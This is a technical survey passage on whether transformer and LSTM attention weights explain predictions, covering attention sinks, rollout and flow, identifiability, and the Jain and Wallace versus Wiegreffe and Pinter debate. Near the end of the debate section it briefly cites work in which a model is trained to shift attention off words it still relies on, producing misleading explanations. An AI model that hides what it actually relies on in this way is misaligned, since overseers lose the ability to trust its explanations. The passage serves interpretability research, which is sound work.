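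A pair of words has many attention weights. BERT, an early transformer trained to fill in masked words, has 12 layers of 12 heads, so it computes 144 weights from "film" to "dull", which can all differ. The weights also aren't specific to an output. The model uses the same weights to compute the logits for "negative review" and "positive review", so they can't show which of the two "dull" supports. After the first layer, the hidden state of "dull" also contains information from other words, so a weight on that position is no longer a weight on the word alone.

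### What the head copies

A weight also leaves out the size of the vector that it multiplies. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write a head's output for token i as

outputᵢ = Σ over tokens j of αᵢⱼ × f(xⱼ)

where αᵢⱼ is the attention weight, xⱼ is the hidden state of token j, and f(xⱼ) is its transformed value vector, meaning the value vector after the head's output matrix has converted it to the length of a hidden state. They propose measuring a token's contribution by the length (norm) of the whole term αᵢⱼf(xⱼ).

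Suppose a head gives one token a weight of 0.9 and another a weight of 0.1, and their transformed value vectors have lengths 0.1 and 5. Their contributions then have lengths 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. The second token contributes more than five times as much as the first, despite its smaller weight.

Kobayashi and colleagues found a milder form of this pattern in BERT on 992 Wikipedia passages. Earlier work had shown that BERT's heads put large weights on punctuation and on the separator token, which marks the end of a passage. The transformed vectors of these tokens were short where the weights were large. The rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for separators and −0.25 for commas and periods. These tokens' contributions were therefore generally small. This supports Clark and colleagues' earlier suggestion that a head attends to the separator when it has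 nothing useful to copy.

For ordinary words the correlation was close to zero (−0.06). Vector lengths within a head typically ranged from 0.78 to 1.22 times their average, so a word with five times the weight of another usually contributed more. Frequent words also had shorter vectors in BERT, so they contributed less than their attention weights alone would suggest. The correlation between a word's frequency rank and its vector length was 0.75, compared with only 0.06 between frequency rank and attention weight.

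In a German-to-English translation model, the lengths of the tokens' contributions matched source words to their translations more accurately than the attention weights did. But length doesn't measure direction. If two tokens contribute (3, 0) and (−3, 0), each contribution has length 3, but they sum to zero. Later layers may also make little use of a long vector.

### Attention sinks

In GPT-type language models, the largest attention weights often go to the first token, which is usually a start marker with no content of its own. Such a token is usually called an attention sink. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) counted the heads in Llama 3.1 that gave the first token an average weight of at least 0.8. They found that 46% of heads did so in the 8-billion-parameter version, 73% in the 70-billion version and 78% in the 405-billion version.

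The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) describes a common explanation, that sinks arise because softmax makes a head's weights add up to 1 even when no token is relevant. If the first token has a short value vector, putting the weight there changes the hidden state very little.

Barbero and colleagues examine a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B, a Google language model. The head puts nearly all its attention weight on the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise on the marker at the start of the text. Among the value vectors they plotted, the marker's is the shortest and the apostrophe's is the longest. A weight near 1 on the marker therefore means that the head contributes little to the model's computation.

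Attention sinks depend more on position than on meaning. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) measured an average weight of 0.563 on the first token. Erasing the token's identity barely changed the weight, to 0.561, but replacing its position vector with the second token's reduced the weight to 0.017. Sinks form differently in other models. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) found that in Llama 2, the first attention layer marks the first token, and a neuron in a later layer then makes that token's hidden state very large. A word repeated many times can trigger the same mechanism and receive similarly high attention.

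### Why a model might need sinks

Barbero and colleagues argue that attention sinks are useful because they prevent over-mixing. With many layers or a long input, repeated attention can make the hidden states of different tokens too similar to distinguish.

Their argument rests on a bound on how much a small change in one input token can affect another token's final hidden state. The bound adds up all the paths between the two tokens through the layers, and each path counts in proportion to the product of the weights along it. If a path has three attention steps with weights of 0.3, the product is 0.027. If a sink takes most of the attention and lowers those weights to 0.05, the product is 0.000125, which is 216 times smaller. (The bound treats the weights as fixed, although a change in the input would also change them.)

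The theory predicts stronger sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer inputs. The Llama results fit the first prediction. To test the second, Barbero and colleagues trained models of about 120 million parameters on the same amount of text, cut into pieces of a different length for each model. Those trained on 128-token pieces developed almost no sinks, while those trained on longer pieces developed many.

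They also changed single words in prompts for Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best". The effect of the change spread much further through the hidden states when they removed the start marker. This test is harder to interpret, because removing the marker may also give the model a kind of input that was absent from its training. In one of their own small models, trained with the marker always first, removing it eliminated the sink but also raised the prediction loss from 2.69 to 7.56.

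Some researchers dispute that a sink carries no information. *BOS Summary* (2026), a paper on models that process images and text, cites an analysis in which the sink encodes global information that affects the output. A large weight on the first token could then mean that the head is retrieving this information, so the length of the value vector needs checking in each case.

### A proof that softmax sometimes requires a sink

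*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, March 2026) proves that a softmax model must have a sink on one kind of task. Each input begins with a start marker and contains one trigger token at a random position. Every token except the marker also carries random content. At the trigger, the model must output the average of all tokens after the marker, up to and including the trigger. Everywhere else it must output zero. The error is the largest distance from the correct output over all possible inputs and positions.

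The theorems cover attention-only models with one head per layer and no residual stream. The softmax results also require sequences of at least four tokens, token vectors with at least five entries, and random content with a bounded probability density.

- **One softmax layer.** Choose any ε and δ above zero. If the model's error is small enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ it gives the start marker a weight of at least 1 − ε at every position except the trigger.
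- **Several softmax layers.** If the error is small enough and the trigger is at the third position or later, then with probability at least 1 − δ there is at least one layer and one position, other than the marker and the trigger, where the marker's weight is at least 1 − ε.
- **One ReLU layer.** Some model has zero error and gives the marker no weight at any position except the trigger. This result needs token vectors with only three entries.

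ReLU attention replaces negative scores with zero and divides the others by the number of tokens so far, not counting the marker. Its weights don't have to add up to 1, so they can all be zero.

The proof for one softmax layer works by contradiction. Suppose the head gives an ordinary token substantial weight at a position where the output must be zero. The value matrix then has to shrink that token's vector almost to zero. But at the trigger, the output is an average that includes the same token's content, so the vector can't be shrunk that much. Where the output must be zero, the head therefore has to put its weight elsewhere. It can use the marker, which attends only to itself and must also have zero output, so its transformed value vector must be close to zero.

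Ran-Milo also trained models on the task, including some with several heads and residual connections. The softmax models developed sinks, though not in every head, and the ReLU models didn't. The apostrophe head in Gemma behaves much as the task requires, since it acts on a trigger and otherwise does nothing. But the theorems don't prove that every sink in a large language model is necessary.

Another way to let a head do nothing is to multiply its output by a learned gate that can be close to zero. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that this eliminated sinks in models trained on 3.5 trillion tokens. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin, 2026) cites a drop in the first token's share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8% in a model with 15 billion parameters. Rizwan and colleagues couldn't reproduce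 the effect in their own models, but these had only about a million parameters. The language model Kimi K3 uses gated attention.

Attention weights alone still don't measure contribution when a head is gated. A gated head can give "dull" a weight of 0.9 and then multiply its whole output by 0.01, so a measure of contribution also has to include the gate.

People who use attention as an importance score sometimes correct for sinks by adjusting the weights. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026), for example, replaces the weights of a response's first few tokens with the average weight. A simpler correction drops the first token and rescales the rest, but this can hide that a head is inactive. If the start marker has a weight of 0.90, "dull" 0.06 and "film" 0.04, rescaling gives "dull" 0.6 and "film" 0.4. The head now appears to read mostly "dull", although it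 may have copied almost nothing.

### Following the weights through the layers

In deeper layers, an attention weight applies to a hidden state that already mixes information from several words. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, used gradients to estimate how much of each hidden state in BERT comes from the word at its own position. The median share was 30.6% after the first layer and 10.7% after the last. In the last two layers, some other word contributed more than the original one at 30% of positions. Yet a simple linear conversion still recovered the original word from the last layer's hidden state 93% of the time.

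Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways to trace attention back to the input words. Both average the weights over the heads in each layer and then account for the residual stream, which carries each hidden state forward unchanged. If W is a layer's table of averaged weights and I is the table that gives each token a weight of 1 on itself, the adjusted table is

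A = 0.5W + 0.5I

Attention rollout multiplies these tables together, from the last layer to the first. The following example has two tokens and two layers. In each cell, the first number is the share from "dull" and the second is the share from "film".

| Token | Layer 1 weights | Layer 1 adjusted | Layer 2 weights | Layer 2 adjusted | Rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dull | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.72, 0.28 |
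| film | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.3, 0.7 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.36, 0.64 |

Information from the input word "dull" can reach the final state of "film" by two paths. It can stay at "dull" in layer 1 and move to "film" in layer 2, which gives 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, or it can move to "film" in layer 1 and stay there in layer 2, which gives 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. The total is 0.36, although the layer 2 weight from "film" to "dull" is only 0.1.

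Attention flow treats the adjusted weights as the capacities of pipes and finds the most that could flow from each input word to the final state. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe. The two paths from "dull" to "film" carry 0.1 and 0.3, so the total flow is 0.4. The flow from "film" to itself is 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8. These scores don't have to add up to 1. Flow takes much longer to compute than rollout. Doubling the number of tokens multiplies the time by about 4 for rollout and 16 for flow.

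Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout and flow on a six-layer model that predicts whether a verb should be singular or plural. They compared each word's score with the effect of blanking out that word. In the last layer, the rank correlation was 0.29 for the raw weights, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. The raw weights in the first layer did almost as well, at 0.69, which makes sense because the hidden states there still represent single words. On a sentiment model based on BERT, the correlations with the gradients were only 0.09 to 0.14 for all three methods.

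*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) points out that Abnar and Zuidema compared their methods only with raw attention. Later comparisons are mixed. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) found that rollout scores from open language models explained at most 2% of the variance in ablation attributions. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) tested eight methods on questions about images. On one measure for correctly answered questions, rollout came fifth with a score of 0.541, compared with 0.560 for a form of relevance propagation and 0.603 for the best method.

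Attention rollout and attention flow both leave out the value vectors and the MLPs, and neither distinguishes support for an output from opposition to it. Both also attribute half of every hidden state to the residual stream, but the residual stream's true share is much closer to 100% when a head's weight falls on a sink token with a short value vector.

Sinks can make rollout almost useless. Suppose every token puts a weight of 0.8 on the start marker in each layer. After the adjustment for the residual stream, each layer moves 0.4 of the other tokens' remaining share to the marker and leaves them with 0.6 of it. After 12 layers the other tokens share 0.6¹², or about 0.2%, and the marker has 99.8%. Even without sinks, rollout is biased towards the beginning of the input in models where tokens attend only to earlier ones, so Abnar and Zuidema recommend adjusting for the number of tokens each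 position can attend to.

### Different weights with the same output

Different attention weights can give a head the same output. Suppose each value vector has only one entry, and the values of "dull", "slow" and "film" are 1, 2 and 3. Weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 give an output of 0.1 + 1.6 + 0.3 = 2. Weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 give 0.4 + 0.4 + 1.2 = 2, even though "slow" now has the least attention instead of the most.

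Brunner and colleagues proved that infinitely many sets of weights give the same output when the input has more tokens than the value vectors have entries. If the weights must also be positive and add up to 1, as softmax requires, the input needs at least two more tokens than the value vectors have entries. There can be exceptions when nearly all the weight is on one token. BERT's value vectors have 64 entries, so with 128 tokens the weights can vary in at least 63 independent directions without changing the output.

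Their remedy, effective attention, removes the part of the weights that has no effect on the output. In the example, both sets of weights reduce to about 0.14, 0.29 and 0.43, which no longer add up to 1. In other cases, some of the weights are negative. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes an alternative whose weights are never negative and add up to 1. When Brunner and colleagues applied effective attention to BERT, the large weights on the separator in the middle layers disappeared, which agrees with the short vectors that Kobayashi and colleagues found there.

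Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) object in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* that the proof considers only how a head uses its weights, not how it produces them. A head computes the weights for all tokens from queries and keys with a limited number of entries (64 in a standard transformer), which rules out many alternative tables of weights. The paper concludes that the weights are more identifiable than the proof suggests, but not always unique.

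The alternative sets of weights also give the same output only for the value vectors of one input. If the value of "slow" rose from 2 to 3 and the weights stayed fixed, the output would rise by 0.8 under the first set and by 0.2 under the second. Someone with internal access can read which set the model used and make this change directly, so the weights still provide information that the head's output alone does not.

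## Whether attention weights explain a prediction

Many papers on language models shade each word of a text by its attention weight, and readers tend to take the darkest words as the reasons for the prediction. In 2019, three papers tested whether the weights support this reading. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that they don't, in four steps:

1. If attention weights faithfully explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of how much each word matters, such as gradients and leave-one-out.
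2. If they faithfully explain it, very different weights should also lead to a different prediction.
3. In common text models, neither of these things happens consistently.
4. So attention weights don't explain predictions.

The models in this dispute were mainly recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time and update a hidden state as they go. Jain and Wallace used an LSTM, a common recurrent network, and ran it over the text in both directions, so each word's hidden state could contain information from every other word. A single attention layer then averaged the hidden states, and a final layer turned the average into a prediction:

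prediction = σ(θ · Σ over words t of αₜhₜ)

Here αₜ is the attention weight of word t, hₜ is its hidden state, θ holds the final layer's weights and σ converts the result to a probability. Unlike a transformer, this model has only one set of attention weights per text. The researchers trained it on ten datasets. Seven were for classification, such as judging movie reviews or finding diabetes in hospital discharge summaries, two were for question answering, and one was for deciding whether a sentence follows from another.

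### Agreement with gradients and leave-one-out

To test the first premise, Jain and Wallace ranked the words of each text by attention weight, by gradient and by leave-one-out. They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ between attention and gradients on IMDB movie reviews was 0.37, so the two rankings agreed on just over two-thirds of the pairs, compared with the half expected from random rankings.

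The table gives the average τ for eight of the tasks, with a range where the classes differ. The last column is for a simple encoder that processes each word separately, used in place of the LSTM.

| Task | Attention and gradients, LSTM | Attention and leave-one-out, LSTM | Attention and gradients, simple encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of sentences (SST) | 0.38 to 0.40 | 0.33 to 0.34 | 0.69 |
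| Sentiment of movie reviews (IMDB) | 0.37 | 0.30 to 0.31 | 0.65 to 0.66 |
| Baseball or hockey (20 Newsgroups) | 0.08 to 0.13 | 0.05 to 0.14 | 0.65 to 0.66 |
| Diabetes | 0.38 to 0.47 | 0.38 to 0.44 | 0.68 |
| Acute or chronic anemia | 0.42 to 0.43 | 0.42 to 0.44 | 0.81 |
| Questions about news articles (CNN) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Questions needing two facts (bAbI) | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.84 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (SNLI) | 0.36 to 0.42 | 0.43 to 0.44 | 0.53 to 0.59 |

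The contrast between the encoders suggests that the problem comes less from attention than from the mixed hidden states it averages. Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, point out that nothing in classifier training makes an LSTM keep a word's information at that word's position. They tried several ways to encourage this, such as penalizing the distance between each hidden state and its word's vector, or adding the task of predicting masked words. They concluded that such changes give more reason to treat a recurrent model's attention weights as faithful explanations.

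There are two objections to using agreement as a test. The first is that most words in a long text hardly matter, and their near-random order lowers τ. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this, but the noise should also have affected the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out, which was still higher than the agreement of either with attention, by 0.2 to 0.25 on average. The second is that this comparison is somewhat biased against attention, since gradients and leave-one-out both track how the output responds to changes in the input.

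Neely and colleagues (2021) object to judging attention by its agreement with other attribution methods. According to Chaszczewicz's summary in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), they argue that measuring agreement makes sense only if one of the methods is already close to ideal. They found little correlation among a range of attribution methods, so we can't tell from attention's disagreement with gradients which of the two is wrong.

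### Removing the items with the most weight

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, avoided this problem by removing the items with the most attention weight and measuring the effect on the model. They trained classifiers to sort questions by topic and to predict review ratings, with five or ten classes per task. To remove an item, they set its attention weight to zero and rescaled the rest. If three items have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, removing the first leaves 0.75 and 0.25. The rescaling keeps the weighted average from shrinking to a size that did not occur in training.

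This test is easier to pass than Jain and Wallace's because it concerns only the hidden states that the attention layer receives. An attention weight could pass it and still be misleading about the importance of the original words.

In the first experiment, Serrano and Smith removed either the item with the highest weight or one chosen at random. The top item nearly always had the larger effect on the output, and most exceptions were near-ties. But the effect was often small. In recurrent models that gave weights to whole sentences, removing the top sentence changed the predicted class in only about 9% to 14% of cases. One reason is that a question about sport, for example, may mention sport in several sentences, any of which is enough to classify it.

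In the second experiment they removed items one after another until the predicted class changed. A good ranking should need few removals. They compared ranking by attention weight with a random order, with ranking by the gradient of the output with respect to each weight, and with ranking by weight times gradient. Attention often beat the random order but did much worse than the gradients. In 10 of the 16 models with an encoder, the gradient order needed fewer removals than the attention order for more than half of the test cases. In all 16, the cases where gradients did better outnumbered the cases where attention did better by at least 1.6 to 1.

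Recurrent models that gave weights to single words often kept their decision until a large share of the text had been removed, even though these texts usually had hundreds of words. The decision changed sooner with encoders that mixed only neighbouring words, and much sooner with no encoder. Without an encoder, attention also did about as well as gradients or better. This fits the high correlations that Jain and Wallace found for their simple encoder.

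Gradients have an advantage in this test because they are specific to the predicted class. A heavily weighted sentence may support a rival class, and removing it strengthens the original decision. Serrano and Smith accept that attention might do better under a looser definition, where an item is important if it pushes the output towards any class. But a reader who sees a highlighted sentence next to a prediction will usually assume that the sentence supports that prediction.

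### Different weights with the same prediction

To test the second premise, Jain and Wallace shuffled each text's attention weights 100 times, keeping the hidden states fixed, and recorded the median change in the output. For many texts, the change was small even though one word had originally had a large weight. In one negative movie review, "waste" had a high weight, and the model gave a probability of 0.01 that the review was positive. Shuffling the weights changed that probability by a median of 0.006.

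Jain and Wallace also searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the original weights while changing the output by at most 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). For the same review, they found weights that emphasised "was" instead of "waste" and left the output at 0.01. They argue that the two words can't both be mainly responsible for the prediction.

They measured the difference between two sets of weights α and β by the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

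JSD(α, β) = ½ KL(α ‖ m) + ½ KL(β ‖ m)

where m is the average of α and β, and KL(α ‖ m) is the sum of αₜ × ln(αₜ/mₜ) over all words. The result is 0 for identical weights and 0.69 for weights that share no words. For a text of two words, swapping weights of 0.9 and 0.1 gives 0.37. The search often came close to the maximum of 0.69.

The main exception was patients whom the model predicted to have diabetes. Changing the weights for these patients usually changed the prediction, probably because a few words in the discharge summary revealed the diagnosis.

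### Whether a trained model could produce those weights

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) found the correlation results convincing but disputed the second premise. They objected first that attention weights can't vary freely, because a layer trained together with the rest of the model computes them from the hidden states. Jain and Wallace overwrote the weights separately for every text, so they never showed that any one model would produce all the adversarial weights. Adversarial weights were also easy to find, because the model reduces the hidden states of a text, 179 for an average IMDB review, to a single number that many different weightings can reproduce.

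Their other objection is that an explanation doesn't have to be the only one. Sufficient reasons in a random forest support this point, since one prediction can have hundreds of them, all correct. The analogy is imperfect because all of those reasons are true of the same forest, while adversarial weights describe a computation that the model didn't carry out. This difference supports using attention as an explanation, since the model used the weights on "waste" and not the adversarial weights on "was".

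Wiegreffe and Pinter then ran four tests on the two-class tasks. They first tested whether attention matters to a task by training models whose attention weights were equal for every word. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of positive predictions that are right with the share of positive cases that the model finds. A perfect score is 1.

| Dataset | Learned weights | Equal weights |
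|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.822 |
| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 |

On the two news datasets, learned attention improved the score by less than 0.01. If a model does equally well without learned attention, we learn little about attention in general from finding other weights that give the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore dropped these datasets and kept SST as a borderline case.

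Text classification may be an unusually weak test of whether attention weights explain a prediction. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020) cites a finding by Vashishth and colleagues that equal attention weights substantially damage a translation model, while random weights barely affect text classification.

The second test measured how much the weights vary between ordinary models. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight models that differed only in their random starting values. The weights varied little on SST but a lot for patients without diabetes, which makes the large divergences that Jain and Wallace found in that group less remarkable.

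### A trained adversary

For the third test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete model to match the original model's predictions while using different weights. On each text, training minimised

TVD(ŷ_adversary, ŷ_original) − λ × KL(α_adversary ‖ α_original)

where TVD is the difference between the two predictions and λ sets how strongly training rewards different weights. This adversary must produce all its weights with one set of parameters, as a real model would.

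The adversarial training partly succeeded. On all four remaining datasets, it produced an adversary whose average JSD from the original weights was between 0.41 and 0.51, whose predictions differed from the original ones by 0.014 to 0.036 on average, and whose F1 score was within 0.01 of the original. The weights were therefore easy to change, but less so than the search on individual texts had suggested. For the phrase "brilliant and moving performances by tom and peter finch", Jain and Wallace's method could put all the weight on one arbitrary word, while the trained adversary still had to give several words more than 0.1 each.

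Tutek and Šnajder doubt that this experiment shows much. The adversary has to copy the original model's predictions, including its mistakes, which pushes it towards the same patterns in the text and therefore similar weights. A large divergence is also ambiguous, because the new weights may point to other words that are just as relevant.

Wiegreffe and Pinter's last test addressed that ambiguity. They trained a simple network that processes each word separately and averages the results using weights supplied from outside the network. If the weights mark informative words, they should help this network too.

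| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for every word | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple network predicted better with the original LSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself, so the LSTM's weights aren't arbitrary. On SST and IMDB, it predicted worse with the adversary's weights than with equal weights. Anemia was an exception, which Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute to the few informative words in those records and to adversarial weights that stayed closer to the original ones.

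These results show that ordinary training tends to put weight on words that help predict the label, but they don't show that the LSTM relied on those words. With the same setting of λ, the adversary scored 0.815 on SST and 0.905 on IMDB, although its weights were nearly useless to the simple network. It must have kept the information it needed in the hidden states of other words. A working model can therefore have misleading attention weights, and you can't tell from the weights alone whether a given model does. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, showed that a model can be trained to move weight off words it still uses.

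### What counts as an explanation

Whether the fourth step follows depends on what counts as an explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish several senses of the word that researchers often conflate. In one sense, an explanation shows part of a model in terms that people understand. Attention weights do this because they are a step in the computation. In another sense, an explanation is a plausible account of a decision, like the reasons people give for their own past actions. Such an explanation can be useful even if it isn't unique, and only studies with people can test it.

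Jain and Wallace disagree with Wiegreffe and Pinter less than the titles of their papers suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept the second premise in principle for the stricter sense of faithfulness, which is the one Jain and Wallace had in mind. If a model can produce several very different sets of weights for the same prediction, the weights don't reveal how the input led to the output. They say their own adversaries should give pause to anyone who hopes to find "one true, faithful interpretation" in attention. Jain and Wallace limit their conclusion mainly to models with complex encoders.

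According to Bastings and Filippova, Grimsley and colleagues (2020) argue that attention can't be a causal explanation because nobody can intervene on it while holding every other variable constant. However, Jain and Wallace did hold the hidden states constant when they replaced the weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter raised a harder problem with that intervention, which is that the altered computation may be one the trained model would never perform.

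### Using a method built for the purpose

Bastings and Filippova think the dispute has overlooked an obvious alternative to attention, saliency methods such as gradients, relevance propagation and leave-one-out. Most people who use attention as an explanation are developers who want to know which input words mattered most to a prediction, and saliency methods were designed to answer that question. They typically cover the whole computation from the input words to the output, whereas an attention weight describes one point in the middle of it. Researchers also keep judging attention by how well it matches gradients, and Bastings and Filippova ask why they don't use the gradients instead.

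Convenience is a weak argument for using attention as an explanation, since computing a gradient takes one line of code in standard software and one backward pass through the model. Attention matters more in translation, where researchers first used it to match words with their translations. Even there, Ding and colleagues found that saliency methods matched the words better than attention did.

This argument succeeds for the goal and the user that Bastings and Filippova specify, but it doesn't show that saliency methods are faithful. They acknowledge that blanking out a word can create an input unlike anything in the training data, that some saliency methods are unreliable, and that a list of scores for single words can't fully explain a deep model. A developer who switches from attention to gradients gets scores that are at least relevant to the right question, but still has to test whether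 they are faithful.

Attention also remains worth studying for other purposes, such as examining what different heads do or training a head to follow the grammar of a sentence. This research is about how the model works, and the weights are direct evidence about one part of it.

### Attention, gradients and LIME in a one-layer model

*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) uses algebra instead of experiments. For a small classifier with one layer of attention, no MLP and no residual stream, it derives exactly how the gradients depend on the attention weights. It also derives an approximation for LIME.

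With a single head, the model's output is

f = Σ over words t of αₜsₜ

where sₜ is the number that the final layer produces from the value vector of word t. We can call it the word's support. It is positive if the word pushes the output towards "positive review" and negative if it pushes the other way. The gradient with respect to the vector eₜ that represents the word is

∇f = αₜ × [W_vᵀw + ((sₜ − f)/√d) × W_kᵀq]

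Here w is the final layer, W_v and W_k are the matrices that produce values and keys, q is the query and d is the length of the keys. The first term in the brackets is the effect of changing what the head copies from the word. The second is the effect of changing the word's key, which shifts the attention weights. Multiplying the gradient by eₜ, a common way to get one score per word, gives

gradient × input = αₜ × [sₜ + zₜ(sₜ − f)]

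where zₜ is the word's attention score before softmax.

For text, LIME makes its variants by blanking out random sets of words. If the text is long and no word repeats, Lopardo and colleagues prove that a word's score is approximately

LIME score = 3/2 × (αₜsₜ − aₜrₜ)

where aₜ and rₜ are the weight and support that the stand-in for a blank would have at that position in a text made up entirely of blanks.

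The following table applies these formulas to a three-word text. This is long enough to show the pattern but too short for the LIME approximation to be accurate. The attention scores before softmax are 1.61, 1.10 and 0.69, and the stand-in has no support.

| Word | Attention weight | Support | Weight × support | Gradient × input | LIME score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dull | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | −1.22 | −0.75 |
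| film | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.03 | 0 |
| great | 0.2 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.69 | 0.6 |

The output is −0.5 + 0 + 0.4 = −0.1, so the model classifies the review as negative. "Film" has a higher attention weight than "great", although "film" contributes nothing to the output. The weights also don't show that "great" counts against the prediction. Gradient × input and LIME show both because they include the final layer, which attention weights leave out.

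The two methods still differ. The gradient score depends on how far a word's support is from the output, while the LIME score depends on the stand-in. If the stand-in's weight times support were 0.1 at every position, every LIME score in the table would fall by 0.15, and "film" would appear to oppose a positive rating.

All the gradient formulas contain αₜ as a factor, which helps explain why attention and gradients agree fairly well in simple models. Lopardo and colleagues caution that this agreement may not hold in deeper ones. They conclude that gradients and LIME give more useful information than attention weights, but that no method is entirely satisfactory. In this model, someone with internal access needs neither gradients nor LIME, because weight times support is easy to compute and adds up exactly to the output.

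### Attention displays and the people who use them

An attention display might help people even if it isn't faithful, but there is little direct evidence that it does. Bastings and Filippova cite an experiment by Strout and colleagues (2019) in which people finished a task faster when shown attention from a model trained with extra supervision on its weights than when shown random attention or ordinary, unsupervised attention. The benefit therefore came from supervising the weights, and it doesn't carry over to weights learned without that supervision.

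Jain and Wallace mention work by Pappas and Popescu-Belis (2016), who found that a model's attention weights correlated with the parts of a text that people considered important, and did so relatively strongly when people agreed with one another. Wiegreffe and Pinter cite research in which explanations written after the fact increased users' trust in a system. Both results are evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness.

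### Which premises hold for multi-layer transformers

The first premise, that faithful weights should agree with other importance measures, is doubtful for transformers too, for the reason Neely and colleagues gave. But experiments that remove words directly also count against raw attention weights as explanations.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, removed the input with the highest weight, in three ways, and checked whether the model became less confident. On three datasets, the model became more confident in 28% to 40% of cases, so the removed input had lowered the model's confidence in its prediction. The rate was about 40% in LXMERT, a transformer that answers questions about images. Multiplying the weights by the length of the value vectors didn't solve the problem, because neither weights nor lengths can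 be negative. Multiplying the weights by their gradients reduced the rate to between 2% and 6% on the three datasets. In separate tests on recurrent and convolutional models, adding layers made nearly every explanation method worse.

Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, tested five encoders, including BERT with an extra attention layer on top. With dot-product attention, the kind that transformers use, removing the word with the highest weight changed the predicted class in 5.4% of cases on average. Ranking words by weight times gradient raised this to 8.2%. Their remedy multiplies each word's hidden state by a learned score that ignores context. It improved the explanations that use gradients, raising their rate to as much as 12.6%, but not those that use raw weights, whose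 rate fell to between 4.3% and 4.8%.

The second premise, that different weights should give different predictions, is a weaker test of explanation. A transformer's head can produce the same output from many sets of weights, and later layers can compensate for changes. Lopardo and colleagues describe work by Wen and colleagues (2024) on transformers that learn to recognise correctly nested brackets. A single layer's attention pattern could be nearly random while accuracy stayed high, so it is risky to infer how a model works from one layer's pattern. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection still applies, because the result doesn't show that the pattern is irrelevant to what that model computed.

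In *LLMs Explain't*, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) raise further doubts about the link between positions and words. They found that by the middle layers a token's hidden state had become much less similar to its original vector. They also shuffled the token vectors, swapped positions and added noise to the attention scores, and the resulting displays still appeared to follow the structure of language. A sensible-looking display is therefore poor evidence of a real relation between words. The loss of similarity is less conclusive, because Brunner and colleagues could usually recover the original word even from BERT's last layer.

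*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) found that average attention weights were nearly the same whether a language model succeeded or failed at following an instruction not to use a certain word. The experiment measured the weights at the point where the model either used the word or avoided it. Where the pull towards the forbidden word was strongest, its mention in the instruction received an average weight of 0.011 when the model failed and 0.012 when it succeeded. The words "do not" received 0.006 in both cases. These averages cover all heads and layers, so they could hide a difference in a few heads, but a display of averaged attention would not have helped explain the failures.

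Raw attention weights are therefore an unreliable guide to which words supported a transformer's output, so the first half of the third step holds. The weights can still contain useful information when someone combines them with gradients or value vectors, or checks them by experiment, so it doesn't follow that attention explains nothing. In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) recommend using attention patterns to form hypotheses and testing these by removing heads. If a head seems to link "dull" to the prediction, removing that head should weaken the effect of "dull". A negative result can still mislead, because two heads may do the same job and the model may need only one of them.

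## Learning which attention heads predict what a language model relied on

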